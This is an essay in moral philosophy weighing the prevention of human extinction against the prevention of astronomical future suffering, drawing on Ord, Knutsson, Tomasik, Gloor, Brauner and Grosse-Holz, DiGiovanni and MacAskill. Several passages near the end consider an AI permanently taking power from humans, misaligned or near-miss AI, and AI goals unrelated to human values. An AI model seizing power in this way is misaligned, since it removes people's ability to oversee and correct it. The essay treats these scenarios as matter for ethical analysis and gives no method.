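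Ord puts most weight on what he calls the worse-for-everyone argument. Suppose we measure happiness and suffering by how much each contributes to a person's own well-being, and that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Each person would gain, but if a unit of suffering counts morally for more than twice as much as a unit of happiness, the result is morally worse. Someone who only wanted to bring about the best outcome would then have to prevent the trade.

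The argument about compensation doesn't apply here, because the people who suffer are the ones who benefit. A pluralist can answer the objection by giving weight to what people choose for themselves and using a high exchange rate only when the harms and benefits fall on different individuals. The pluralist then has to give up pure negative utilitarianism but can still be concerned about s-risks, because their victims would not have chosen to suffer.

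Ord also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) objected that the essay makes strong claims without pointing readers to publications that dispute them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academics who have described their own views as negative utilitarian or close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist.

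### The world destruction objection

The most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that it would require anyone able to kill everyone to do so. According to Knutsson (2019), Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in Swedish in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance some evils. R. N. Smart made the argument in English in 1958, in reply to Popper. Popper answered that the conclusion would probably follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but that he had meant minimising suffering only as one of several rules of thumb for public policy.

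Suffering-focused views differ on whether painlessly ending all life would be good. If only suffering counts, it would be good as long as life would otherwise contain some suffering and nothing worse would follow. On a threshold view, it would be good if it prevented suffering beyond the threshold. On a view with a finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering, it would be good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering were below that rate.

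None of this shows that killing everyone would be right. That conclusion also requires the utilitarian premise that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, which a pluralist who believes in a right not to be killed can reject.

Knutsson replies on behalf of people who accept the premise. Traditional utilitarians want the largest possible total of happiness minus suffering. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total, this would be right under traditional utilitarianism, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson the academic literature has barely mentioned it since, while philosophers still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism. If the replacements would have both more happiness and more suffering,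 with a larger surplus of happiness, the killing would be right under traditional utilitarianism but wrong under negative utilitarianism.

Knutsson finds killing to create extra happiness harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering. He considers killing more acceptable in cases such as putting down a badly injured animal or a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. These cases don't easily support killing everyone, including innocent people who want to live. He also rejects a common utilitarian defence, that good people should cultivate a disposition never to kill in this way. Recommending that disposition doesn't settle whether the act itself would be right, and both kinds of utilitarian can recommend it.

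His reply works against Ord, who describes himself as very sympathetic to utilitarianism and so needs to explain why replacement troubles him less. It doesn't work against someone who thinks killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences, since that person can reject both theories. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the problem by basing negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires ending all sentient life.

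### Why holders reject raising extinction risk

The suffering-focused writers who discuss this question firmly oppose trying to cause extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that activism should be non-violent and cooperative, and Gloor wrote that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks.

Tomasik gives the most detailed argument for cooperation. He argues that fighting the supporters of space settlement would give suffering reducers only a tiny chance of complete success, while the compromise he proposes would give them a much better chance of getting a good part of what they want. He compares the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating. Groups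 with opposing aims could similarly stop funding work against each other and put the money into a project both support. Tomasik at first resisted this conclusion when Carl Shulman, another researcher, suggested it to him, but later decided that Shulman was right.

Hostile action could also backfire. Tomasik fears that suffering reducers would be despised, much as the Unabomber's attacks hurt the reputation of other critics of technology, and that people who already care about suffering would turn away from the cause. A catastrophe that left survivors could produce the harsher second civilisation that Gloor worried about. Knutsson notes that even if all humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and that if all sentient life on Earth disappeared, it could evolve again.

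Moral uncertainty gives a further reason, because a mistake about the value of human survival could be impossible to correct. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a "moral parliament" in which moral views get votes according to how plausible a person finds them. Suffering reduction would get many votes, but views that value humanity's future would get some too. The Center thinks that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

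Most of these reasons depend on circumstances, so a critic could ask which would still hold if cooperation stopped being beneficial. Gloor answers that morality includes duties to other people as well as care for those who suffer. He thinks these duties require respecting other people's life goals, and many people's goals depend on humanity continuing.

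## The case for the step without suffering-focused ethics

Classical utilitarians hold that a unit of happiness is as good as a unit of suffering is bad, and many people who aren't utilitarians would agree. On the invented figures used earlier, anyone who weighs the two equally would value the extinction project about twelve times as highly as the suffering project. They could still put s-risks first if they accept a moral principle that doesn't depend on this weighting, or if the facts support prioritising survival less strongly than those figures assume.

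### Creating lives and improving them

The procreation asymmetry is one such principle, since it concerns whether to create a life, not how to weigh the experiences within it. A couple might agree that an existing person's joys make up for her pains and still see no reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. Teruji Thomas's *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019) explains the asymmetry in terms of complaints. Someone who has a miserable life can complain about whoever decided to create her, but if nobody creates a happy person, there is no victim to complain.

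In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well depend on those people existing. He rejects the view that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He compares creating people to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but knowing that you would keep it is no reason to make it.

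Thomas's figures show how much the asymmetry changes the comparison between extinction and s-risks. He supposes that extinction would kill about eight billion people and might also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. By total welfare, a one-in-a-million chance of those lives could matter as much as everyone now alive, but under the asymmetry only the eight billion deaths count as a loss. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 80 million people in expectation, while cutting the chance of a future with 10¹⁶ miserable lives by just one in a hundred million would prevent 100 million such lives in expectation. The comparison is rough because a death and a miserable life are different harms, but it shows why a longtermist who accepts the asymmetry might turn to s-risks. Baumann thinks that finding the asymmetry more plausible than any rival view about creating lives could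 be enough reason to do so.

Futures that contain both happy and miserable people are harder to judge. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam, who stands for the present generation, has a good life whatever we do. We can create no one else, or we can create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, along with Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Only Abel would have a complaint, so some versions of the asymmetry forbid creating all three. Since any long future will include some bad lives, these versions seem to favour extinction. Thomas is not convinced, and borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they might justify creating all three.

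Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reaches a similar result with numbers for lifetime welfare, where a life below zero is not worth living:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

On the asymmetry, adding two lives worth living is neutral, so A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C. Yet C contains a miserable life that would make things worse if added alone. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding neutral lives can cancel out bad things that come with them.

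Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore believe that a mixed future is no worse than an empty one. This doesn't threaten work on s-risks that prevents miserable lives and leaves the happy ones unchanged, since everything such work changes matters morally. But most large interventions also change the number of happy people, and greedy neutrality might cancel out the good they do as well. Broome takes greediness as a reason to reject the claim that adding good lives is neutral.

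The asymmetry also has less to offer when the choice is between preventing s-risks and making a good future better. Thomas sketches a theory that compares two futures by adding up three things:

- the difference in welfare for people who exist in both futures;
- the difference in welfare between equal numbers of the people who exist in only one future or the other;
- the welfare of any extra people in the larger future, but only if their lives would be bad.

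The second item covers most of the distant future, because present choices affect who is born. It gives equal weight to raising a future population from good lives to excellent ones and raising an equally large population by the same amount from misery to a neutral level. On this theory, preventing s-risks can take priority over preventing extinction without having any special priority over building a happier society. However, Thomas thinks a great many views that include the asymmetry would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

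The asymmetry is itself disputed. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but remark that the asymmetry has proved surprisingly hard to defend. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of moral reason. Accepting the asymmetry also doesn't commit anyone to giving survival a low priority. Mogensen lists Frick among the philosophers who think that humanity itself is valuable and worth conserving, so a defender of the asymmetry can still have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

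### Uncertainty about morality

Few people are sure which moral theory is right, and some writers think this uncertainty favours reducing s-risks. Utilitarians, defenders of rights and religious moralists disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all think vast, severe suffering would make it worse. DiGiovanni suggests that reducing s-risks could therefore be the best choice for someone who is uncertain, even if it is not the top priority on most views, including the one they find most likely.

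Agreement that suffering is bad is not enough to support that conclusion, because every view might approve of one project while most rank another far above it. A common proposal is to take each theory's estimate of how much good an option would do, multiply it by one's confidence in the theory, and add up the results. This requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the answer. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in an exchange rate of 1 and 10 per cent confident in an exchange rate of 1,000. If both views agree on the value of a unit of happiness, the average badness of a unit of suffering is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101 units of happiness. If they agree instead on the badness of a unit of suffering, a unit of happiness is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 on average, or about 0.9 units of suffering, which gives an exchange rate of about 1.1. The break-even rate in the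 original calculation was about 11, so s-risks take priority under the first choice of unit and extinction takes priority under the second.

Mogensen discusses a method, proposed by MacAskill and colleagues, that avoids choosing a unit by rescaling the theories so that each one's values vary equally across the available options. Theories that a person finds equally likely then get equal weight. In a choice between two projects, the rescaled difference in value is equally large on every theory, so the method picks the project that is better according to theories that together have more than half of the person's confidence. Under this method, moral uncertainty gives s-risks top priority only for people who already think it more likely than not that s-risks deserve it.

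Uncertainty can also lower the value of survival. On some theories, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain positive level, called the critical level. Total utilitarians set the level at zero, and Mogensen knows of no plausible theory that sets it lower. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in a level of zero and 20 per cent confident in a level of 10 will mostly act as if the level were 2, and will count large numbers of barely good lives as a loss. Mogensen concludes that such asymmetries make uncertain people more pessimistic about the value of human survival, though he allows that theories ranking populations by average welfare might have the opposite effect. A lower value for survival makes extinction prevention less attractive, but it doesn't show that s-risk work can achieve much.

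Moral uncertainty might also support the opposite priority. DiGiovanni reports an argument by MacAskill that people who are unsure what matters should preserve option value, meaning the ability to choose better later. If humanity survives, later generations can think for centuries about what is valuable and act on what they learn, which extinction would prevent. Working on survival might be the wrong choice given what we now believe, but on this argument the loss is small compared with the chance of discovering something important that we would otherwise have missed.

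DiGiovanni replies that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which ordinary human values have lost control. Survival preserves option value only if somebody keeps the power to use it, and if an AI permanently takes power from humans, their descendants may be alive but unable to act on anything they learn. The same could happen if people settle space before they have reflected enough, because the distances between civilisations would make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral aim.

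This reply works well for s-risks that involve lock-in. It is less convincing for a future in which humans stay in charge and cause vast suffering through indifference, as they do now with factory farming, because later generations could still notice the mistake and correct it. It also doesn't rank the two dangers. Both threaten the opportunity to learn, and preventing an AI takeover protects it from both, so someone who cares mainly about option value might work on that, with s-risks as one reason among several.

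### Imposing risks for other people's benefit

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts from what people owe to those they put in danger. Philosophers of risk generally hold that exposing others to danger needs a justification even if no harm results. A hermit with no family who risks drowning by swimming alone does little that anyone could object to. Risking another person's life to make a fortune for oneself is much worse, because the person endangered has not consented and has no share in the gain, while the person who decides profits.

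Knutsson thinks that imposing a risk of great harm is especially wrong when the benefit is pure, meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. Most everyday benefits are not pure. Entertainment relieves boredom, for example, and convenience reduces frustration. More intense pleasure from a meal would be a pure benefit if it had no other effect. Coming into existence with a happy life might also be one, since a person who never existed would not have lacked anything.

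He illustrates the difference with two drives. In the first, we find a badly injured person who needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, and we drive to the hospital faster than usual, which slightly increases the risk to pedestrians. This seems right. In the second, we drive the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense, which seems unjustifiable. Both drives impose the same risk, but only the first spares anyone from something bad.

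In Knutsson's view, large-scale space settlement to fill the universe with happy lives would have all the troubling features: the possible harm is extreme, future beings cannot consent, and the benefit is pure. A defender might answer that each future person also has a good chance of happiness, much as a child whose health is uncertain may turn out well or badly. Knutsson thinks this misdescribes the gamble. The good and bad outcomes are such different histories that different individuals would plausibly live in each. If the bad one comes about, its victims will never have had a chance at the happy lives, which would have gone to other people.

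The argument doesn't use an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, so someone who weighs them equally within a life can accept it. But they may doubt the comparison with driving, because the second drive risks a severe injury for a little extra pleasure, whereas settling space might give vast numbers of people lives full of friendship and achievement. Knutsson says his analysis doesn't merely apply his doubts about positive value, but readers who think happy lives are great goods have more reason than he does to accept some risk for their sake.

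Preventing extinction also differs from filling the universe. Saving eight billion people from death prevents harm as well as providing a benefit, and Knutsson agrees that any deaths in an extinction should matter as much as they would in another disaster of the same size. He adds that there would be something selfish about a group securing its own survival by exposing later generations to great harm. But it's less clear that someone who stops a pandemic imposes the risks that the survivors' descendants may create centuries later. Knutsson notes a related difficulty with omissions, since it seems a stretch to say that an adult who decides not to have a child imposes on others a danger that the child would have reduced.

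Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This limits how people may pursue other goals, but it gives them no reason to spend most of their time on s-risks they would play no part in causing. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that something else deserves the effort more. He suggests measures that people with different priorities could support, such as helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might also make future wars less rewarding for aggressors.

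### Precautions and shared priorities

Gloor argues that people who care about the long-term future should plan as a community with a portfolio of projects, because their values differ. Each value system with substantial support would get some of the community's effort, and people would do the work they are best suited to. The portfolio could combine AI alignment research with safeguards against s-risks, so that together they make a good future more likely and reduce s-risks overall. Gloor has used this idea to appeal to alignment researchers in particular.

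Someone who gives suffering no extra weight could still support some work on s-risks. They might be unsure what they would value after more reflection, follow a rule of helping others' causes when the help is valuable and requires little of them, or expect cooperation in return. None of these reasons would make s-risks the whole community's top priority, though an individual with the right skills could end up working only on them. Gloor adds that the portfolio need not include s-risks if even the best-placed researchers can't find anything useful to do about them.

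A stronger duty follows from what Gloor calls minimal morality. In *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), he rejects the idea that some things are objectively good regardless of anyone's interests or goals. He distinguishes minimal morality, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", from the ambitious morality of people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can. He thinks ambitious morality has no single correct form, just as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be models of athletic fitness. One person may try to create as many happy lives as possible and another may try to prevent miserable ones, but minimal morality applies to both.

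Gloor imagines a court in which possible people address those who might create them. They can make complaints, which anyone who cares about fairness has to take seriously, and appeals, which matter only to creators who already want to benefit them. Appeals can conflict: one possible person might ask for the best chance of a happy existence and accept some risk of a bad one, while another might not mind never existing and ask only to avoid a bad life. Complaints are more basic. One complaint is against creating minds that will regret having been born, and another is against creating minds doomed to constant misery, even if their makers have given them a desire to exist.

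People who want a huge and happy future owe something to those who might suffer in it. Gloor compares them to parents who want many children. Such parents are free to have them, but must take reasonable precautions so that none of the children predictably ends up unhappy. People hoping to settle the galaxy would similarly have to take precautions against accidentally causing an s-risk, even if they thought the expected happiness far outweighed the danger.

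It is less clear how demanding these precautions are. Gloor acknowledges that the scope of minimal morality is fuzzy. The complaints are also not absolute, since a creator who acted on a defensible idea of what is best for possible people may have an answer to them. A utilitarian who accepted a small risk of misery for a large chance of happiness could claim to have granted the first person's appeal. Minimal morality supports checking large projects for s-risks and paying for affordable safeguards, which is much less demanding than putting s-risks above everything else.

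### Classical utilitarianism and the facts

A classical utilitarian can't appeal to complaints or consent, except as guides to what produces the most happiness and least suffering. That leaves the practical argument that s-risk work should take priority if it does more good than other work.

One reason to prioritise s-risks, even without suffering-focused ethics, is that very few people work on them. When a field is new, nobody has yet taken its best opportunities. But Baumann warns that counting today's researchers isn't enough, because future people may do the work. Helping wild animals and invertebrates is also highly neglected, so neglect alone doesn't favour s-risks over those causes. DiGiovanni adds that people with other aims may already be doing some of the most useful work. For example, reducing political polarisation might lower s-risks, and many people already work on that because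 they want better government.

Another possible reason is that dystopia is easier to produce than utopia. DiGiovanni suggests that an excellent future requires many conditions to hold at once, whereas one relatively simple change could add an enormous amount of suffering. Gloor similarly argues that most people want freedom, variety and contact with reality, which are hard to supply in large quantities. A dystopia could be repetitive and offer its inhabitants no choices, so it would be easier to fill with bad things.

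Gloor's point is more useful to people with many values than to a classical utilitarian. If pleasure is the only good, a utopia could also be one blissful moment repeated endlessly, which would need no more freedom or variety than a dystopia of repeated agony. DiGiovanni's point about the number of conditions still applies, because somebody with power has to want the happiness. But if dystopia can come about in many simple ways, it may be hard to prevent.

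DiGiovanni argues that a modest effort could achieve more if it aimed to prevent AI systems from causing astronomical suffering. That might require controlling only a few aspects of their behaviour, whereas making them share human goals almost perfectly may be extremely difficult. He points out that this effort helps only if AI developers would not solve those smaller problems anyway.

Given the two projects in the original calculation, a classical utilitarian should put s-risks first if the future will contain less than nine times as much happiness as suffering. At the calculation's assumed ratio of a hundred to one, the suffering project would have to remove about 12 per cent of future suffering, instead of 1 per cent, to take priority. Factory farming is one reason to expect a low ratio, but Baumann also gives reasons for optimism: many people try to do good, few deliberately want to cause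 harm, and better technology may let people get what they want without making anyone suffer.

### Which arguments support top priority

Of these arguments, the procreation asymmetry and the argument from favourable facts can make preventing s-risks someone's top priority. The asymmetry gives it priority mainly over preventing extinction, and only for people who have no other strong reason to value humanity's survival. The favourable facts would make it the top priority for any utilitarian, but it is uncertain whether they hold. Moral uncertainty supports giving s-risks some attention, but it supports making them the top priority only under certain ways of comparing moral theories. Knutsson's argument supports limiting the risks people may take for the sake of a larger future, while Gloor's arguments support taking precautions against s-risks and giving them a share of the community's effort.

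Partly accepting two arguments can have the same effect as fully accepting one. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in the procreation asymmetry and otherwise a classical utilitarian. For simplicity, this example leaves out the deaths of people now alive, and assumes that both views measure suffering in the same units and that future happiness counts for nothing under the asymmetry. The expected value of future happiness is then half what it would be under classical utilitarianism alone. With a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, the extinction project is worth 0.001 × (50 − 1) = 0.049, still about six times the 0.008 of the suffering project. The two projects become equal when the ratio of happiness to suffering falls to 18 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 without the asymmetry. A person half convinced by the asymmetry therefore needs to be only about half as pessimistic about the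 future to put s-risks first.

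## The case for keeping extinction and alignment first

Longtermists who still put preventing extinction ahead of preventing astronomical suffering (s-risks) usually expect a surviving civilisation to contain far more happiness than suffering, well above the ratios of 9 to 1 or 18 to 1 at which s-risks would come first. They also think extinction is more probable than the worst s-risks. They see alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act on human goals, as protection against both, since people who control their AI can use it to prevent suffering.

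The argument from probability is strongest for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and the worst s-risk a 0.1 per cent chance, and that a year's work could remove a hundredth of either risk. If the worst future is as bad as the best one is good, extinction replaces a future worth 1 with one worth 0, and the s-risk replaces it with one worth −1. The s-risk is twice as bad but a hundred times less likely, so work on extinction does fifty times as much good. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the s-risk is 1 + w times as bad as extinction, and the two kinds of work do equal good when w is 99. For someone with a low exchange rate w, an s-risk's vast scale can't make up for its low probability, because extinction would prevent a happy future on the same scale.

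Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue on practical grounds that people already know of specific extinction risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and that preventing extinction would make a difference for millions of years. Most other ways of improving the distant future, such as changing today's values in the hope that the changes last, seem less urgent and less powerful to them. They acknowledge that the gap may be small and that someone may find better methods.

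### Why the future might be mostly happy

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if the present world spread through space. Most people report being content with their lives, but factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may too. Insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one, so the answer depends on how much small creatures count. In their model, the future is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an insect with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, which is enough for suffering wild animals to outweigh happy people. They conclude that extrapolating from the present world can't show whether settling space would be good.

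Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what future agents will want, since better technology will make it easier for them to get it. They compare those wants with the values that people today would hold after long reflection. The two could match, be opposed or be unrelated. They argue that unrelated goals are far more likely than opposite ones because there are so many possible things to want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, for example, has no particular aversion to flourishing life. They also argue that kindness is more common than cruelty among humans, since societies have rules against hurting others but not against helping them, and people cause most of today's suffering through indifference. They admit that this is hard to quantify.

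Indifference could still cause enormous suffering if future agents used sentient machines as tools. The reply is that a mind built to be happy could produce far more feeling from the same resources than a mind built to work, which produces feelings only as a by-product. Human brains, for example, use about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that goes into conscious experience. If altruists controlled just 1 per cent of all resources, and minds built for happiness produced a thousand times as much feeling per unit of resources as working minds, happiness would exceed suffering by about ten to one even if all other resources went to working minds that suffered.

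Judging by today's animals may also make us too pessimistic about what such working minds would feel. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because a single injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can increase its number of offspring by as much. Engineers designing a digital mind would not face the same pressure.

Someone could also create minds to make them suffer, out of sadism or to extort concessions from people who care about their suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose, as what they call a wild guess, that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would share after reflection as on goals directly opposed to them. If happiness and suffering followed the same ratio, preventing extinction would be clearly better for a classical utilitarian. But the break-even exchange rate between suffering and happiness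 in the original calculation would fall from about 11 to about 4.4, so someone who gave suffering five times the weight of happiness would put s-risks first.

The pair conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views on which only welfare matters, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They argue that good futures contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, without claiming that most futures will be good. Their reason is that powerful agents in good futures deliberately produce what we value, while those in bad futures mostly pursue things that don't matter to us. They give little weight to option value, since the agents in charge of the worst futures would be the least likely to correct them.

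### A million to one

Some people expect a far more favourable ratio than 40 to 1. Althaus and Gloor report private estimates of a million to one. They accept that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering, perhaps a good deal more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think nobody understands the future well enough to justify such an extreme ratio, and that forecasters should move towards a more even one to allow for unknown causes of suffering and errors in their whole picture of the future. In their view, an estimate of a million to one suggests overconfidence or wishful thinking unless an enormous amount of evidence supports it.

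Even slight doubt can greatly lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of a model that predicts a ratio of a million to one, and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to a future of the same size with equal amounts of each. The expected ratio falls to about 200 to 1. To keep it above 500,000 to 1, they would have to give the second future a probability below about two in a million.

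An optimist can answer that the two futures would differ in size. If the future with equal amounts contained only a thousandth as much experience, the ratio would still be about 165,000 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that indifferent agents would produce comparatively little value or disvalue supports this answer. But it doesn't cover futures in which someone deliberately creates suffering, or in which sentient tools are very numerous and very unhappy. Anyone who expects a ratio of a million to one must be almost certain that neither will happen on a large scale.

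### If humanity dies out

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humans go extinct, other intelligent life might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space humans would have taken. The comparison so far has assumed that extinction leaves the universe empty. The values humans would hold after reflection are probably closer to those of their descendants than to those of another species. People who expect human settlement to be bad should therefore expect alien settlement to be worse, which gives them a reason to prevent extinction.

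In a 2021 critique, DiGiovanni calculated how much worse than human settlement the alternative would have to be. If human settlement would cause 1 unit of suffering, and others would settle space after human extinction with probability p and cause x units, then preventing extinction reduces expected suffering only if px is greater than 1. With Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess of 30 per cent for p, the other settlers would have to cause more than three times as much suffering as humans. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows they would. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and some animals, but they have also built factory farms and show more planned aggression than other primates. Later settlers would also reach less of the universe, so their settlements would have to be worse still.

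Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. For this argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad for those beings or things. Combined with the guess of 40 to 1, this means that about 5 per cent of the resources spent for or against our values would go to relieving existing suffering, and 2.5 per cent to creating more. Human survival would then prevent twice as much suffering as it caused, though they call this an upper bound.

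The result depends heavily on the guess of 40 to 1. DiGiovanni expects future agents to favour the spread of life, because those who do will tend to multiply. Their efforts to help others could increase suffering as a side effect. He thinks no one should assume a ratio above 10 to 1. At that ratio, the share of resources that creates suffering rises to about 10 per cent, more than twice the share that relieves it.

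Finally, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that work against extinction has other benefits. Measures against pandemics and nuclear war also prevent smaller disasters, which are much more likely and could leave survivors with worse values and a hurried race to build dangerous technology. By a rough estimate, preventing these smaller disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Work against extinction also tends to promote peace and cooperation, which would help people avoid many of the worst futures. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but notes that anyone who mainly wants more of it could promote it directly, and that the most plausible ways to reduce s-risks promote it too.

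A suffering-focused person therefore need not regard human survival as bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that even on the moral outlook least favourable to preventing extinction, the value of most work to prevent it is roughly neutral and highly uncertain. The exception is work to prevent misaligned AI from causing extinction, which they think is probably good even on that outlook.

### Which claims depend on symmetric values

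The arguments about alien settlers, existing suffering and cooperation apply whatever exchange rate people accept between happiness and suffering, and DiGiovanni mostly disputes their factual assumptions. But the argument that deliberately created happiness will outweigh accidental suffering assumes that happy minds can make up for miserable ones. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, a future with 40 times as many blissful minds as tormented ones is still terrible.

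DiGiovanni argues that symmetric views also have an implausible consequence, called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On these views, a world with any number of people living in bliss, without suffering, could be worse than one where even more people endure nothing but agony, as long as the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. A moderately high exchange rate doesn't avoid this, since it only increases the number of barely good lives needed. He takes this as a reason to consider stronger views, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. He grants that these views have counterintuitive consequences too, so his argument supports taking them seriously more than it supports settling on one of them.

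His argument to people who don't give suffering special weight relies on the idea that an excellent future is harder to produce than a terrible one. Anyone who values many things besides pleasure could consider a typical future worse than nothing, because it would contain some suffering and few of those other goods. Survival would then be good only if the rare excellent futures were good enough to compensate.

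DiGiovanni is also less confident that moral progress will reduce suffering. Someone in 1921 who expected such progress to prevent any large rise in human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee the growth of factory farming. He estimates that even a one-in-a-million chance of people spreading wild animals, or simulations of them, across a million Earth-sized planets would mean more expected suffering than human extinction would. But a one-in-a-million chance that humans rescue animals on a million planets would count just as heavily in favour of survival. Without evidence about which is more likely, the estimate does little to show that survival increases suffering.

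### Good is not the same as best

DiGiovanni argues that even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that preventing extinction has positive expected value, something else could have more, so their conclusion isn't enough to set priorities. DiGiovanni also suggests that longtermists with different values might agree more easily on reducing s-risks and improving the quality of the future. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, similarly argues in an essay that preventing extinction should be the priority only if human survival and expansion into space have highly positive expected value.

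Brauner and Grosse-Holz want work against extinction to be a key part of what longtermists fund, but they don't claim it should be a top priority. They also support other efforts to improve the future, including research on the worst outcomes from AI, and think these are probably more attractive for people with strongly suffering-focused values. The case for putting extinction first therefore needs the claims about probability and practical leverage as well as optimism about the future.

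Alignment research is the strongest candidate for a priority both sides could share. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that on nearly all moral views, a future shaped by human values is better than one shaped by an AI with arbitrary goals. But preventing an AI takeover reduces suffering only if the AI would cause more of it than humans would, and DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less. If so, the only remaining reasons for preventing a takeover are those based on happiness and on the lives of people alive now.

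Human control also prevents only the suffering that the people in charge want to prevent. A company or government with a perfectly obedient AI could use it to run factory farms more cheaply. And an AI that is almost aligned could cause more suffering than one that isn't aligned at all (a "near miss").

### Making good futures better

MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, also questions whether preventing extinction should come first, but on more hopeful grounds. It distinguishes Surviving, the probability that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. In MacAskill's illustration, we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of the best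 feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the whole risk to survival.

These figures measure how much there is to gain, but MacAskill thinks improving good futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes. He therefore gives the two roughly similar priority and doesn't claim that Flourishing should come first.

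He also argues that worlds that survive only because of work against extinction are likely to be worse than average, because a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz seem to disagree. They expect a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space to be well coordinated. Both views can be right if most surviving civilisations are well run but those that only just survive are not. Extra work against extinction adds to the number that only just survive.

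The series is pessimistic about how close a surviving civilisation would come to the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that such a future is a narrow target. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* lists some of the questions a society could get wrong, such as how to treat digital beings, how to share out space, and how much suffering to accept for the sake of happiness. A single serious mistake could lose most of the possible value, even if the society seemed wonderful to the people living in it.

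Missing out on value is different from causing vast suffering. MacAskill says that s-risks count as failures of Flourishing and might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on what anyone can do about these risks. But the series focuses on making good futures better and gives less attention to futures worse than nothing. For example, one of its models multiplies factors that each lie between zero and one, so the value of the future can never be negative. The forum essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since it isn't hard to imagine people creating a future with negative value.

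An average can also hide such futures. A Flourishing of 10 per cent could mean that every surviving civilisation reaches a tenth of the best feasible value, or that survival brings a 55 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 45 per cent chance of one as bad as that future is good. In the first case there may be no s-risk to prevent, but in the second, preventing the bad future would be urgent even for a classical utilitarian.

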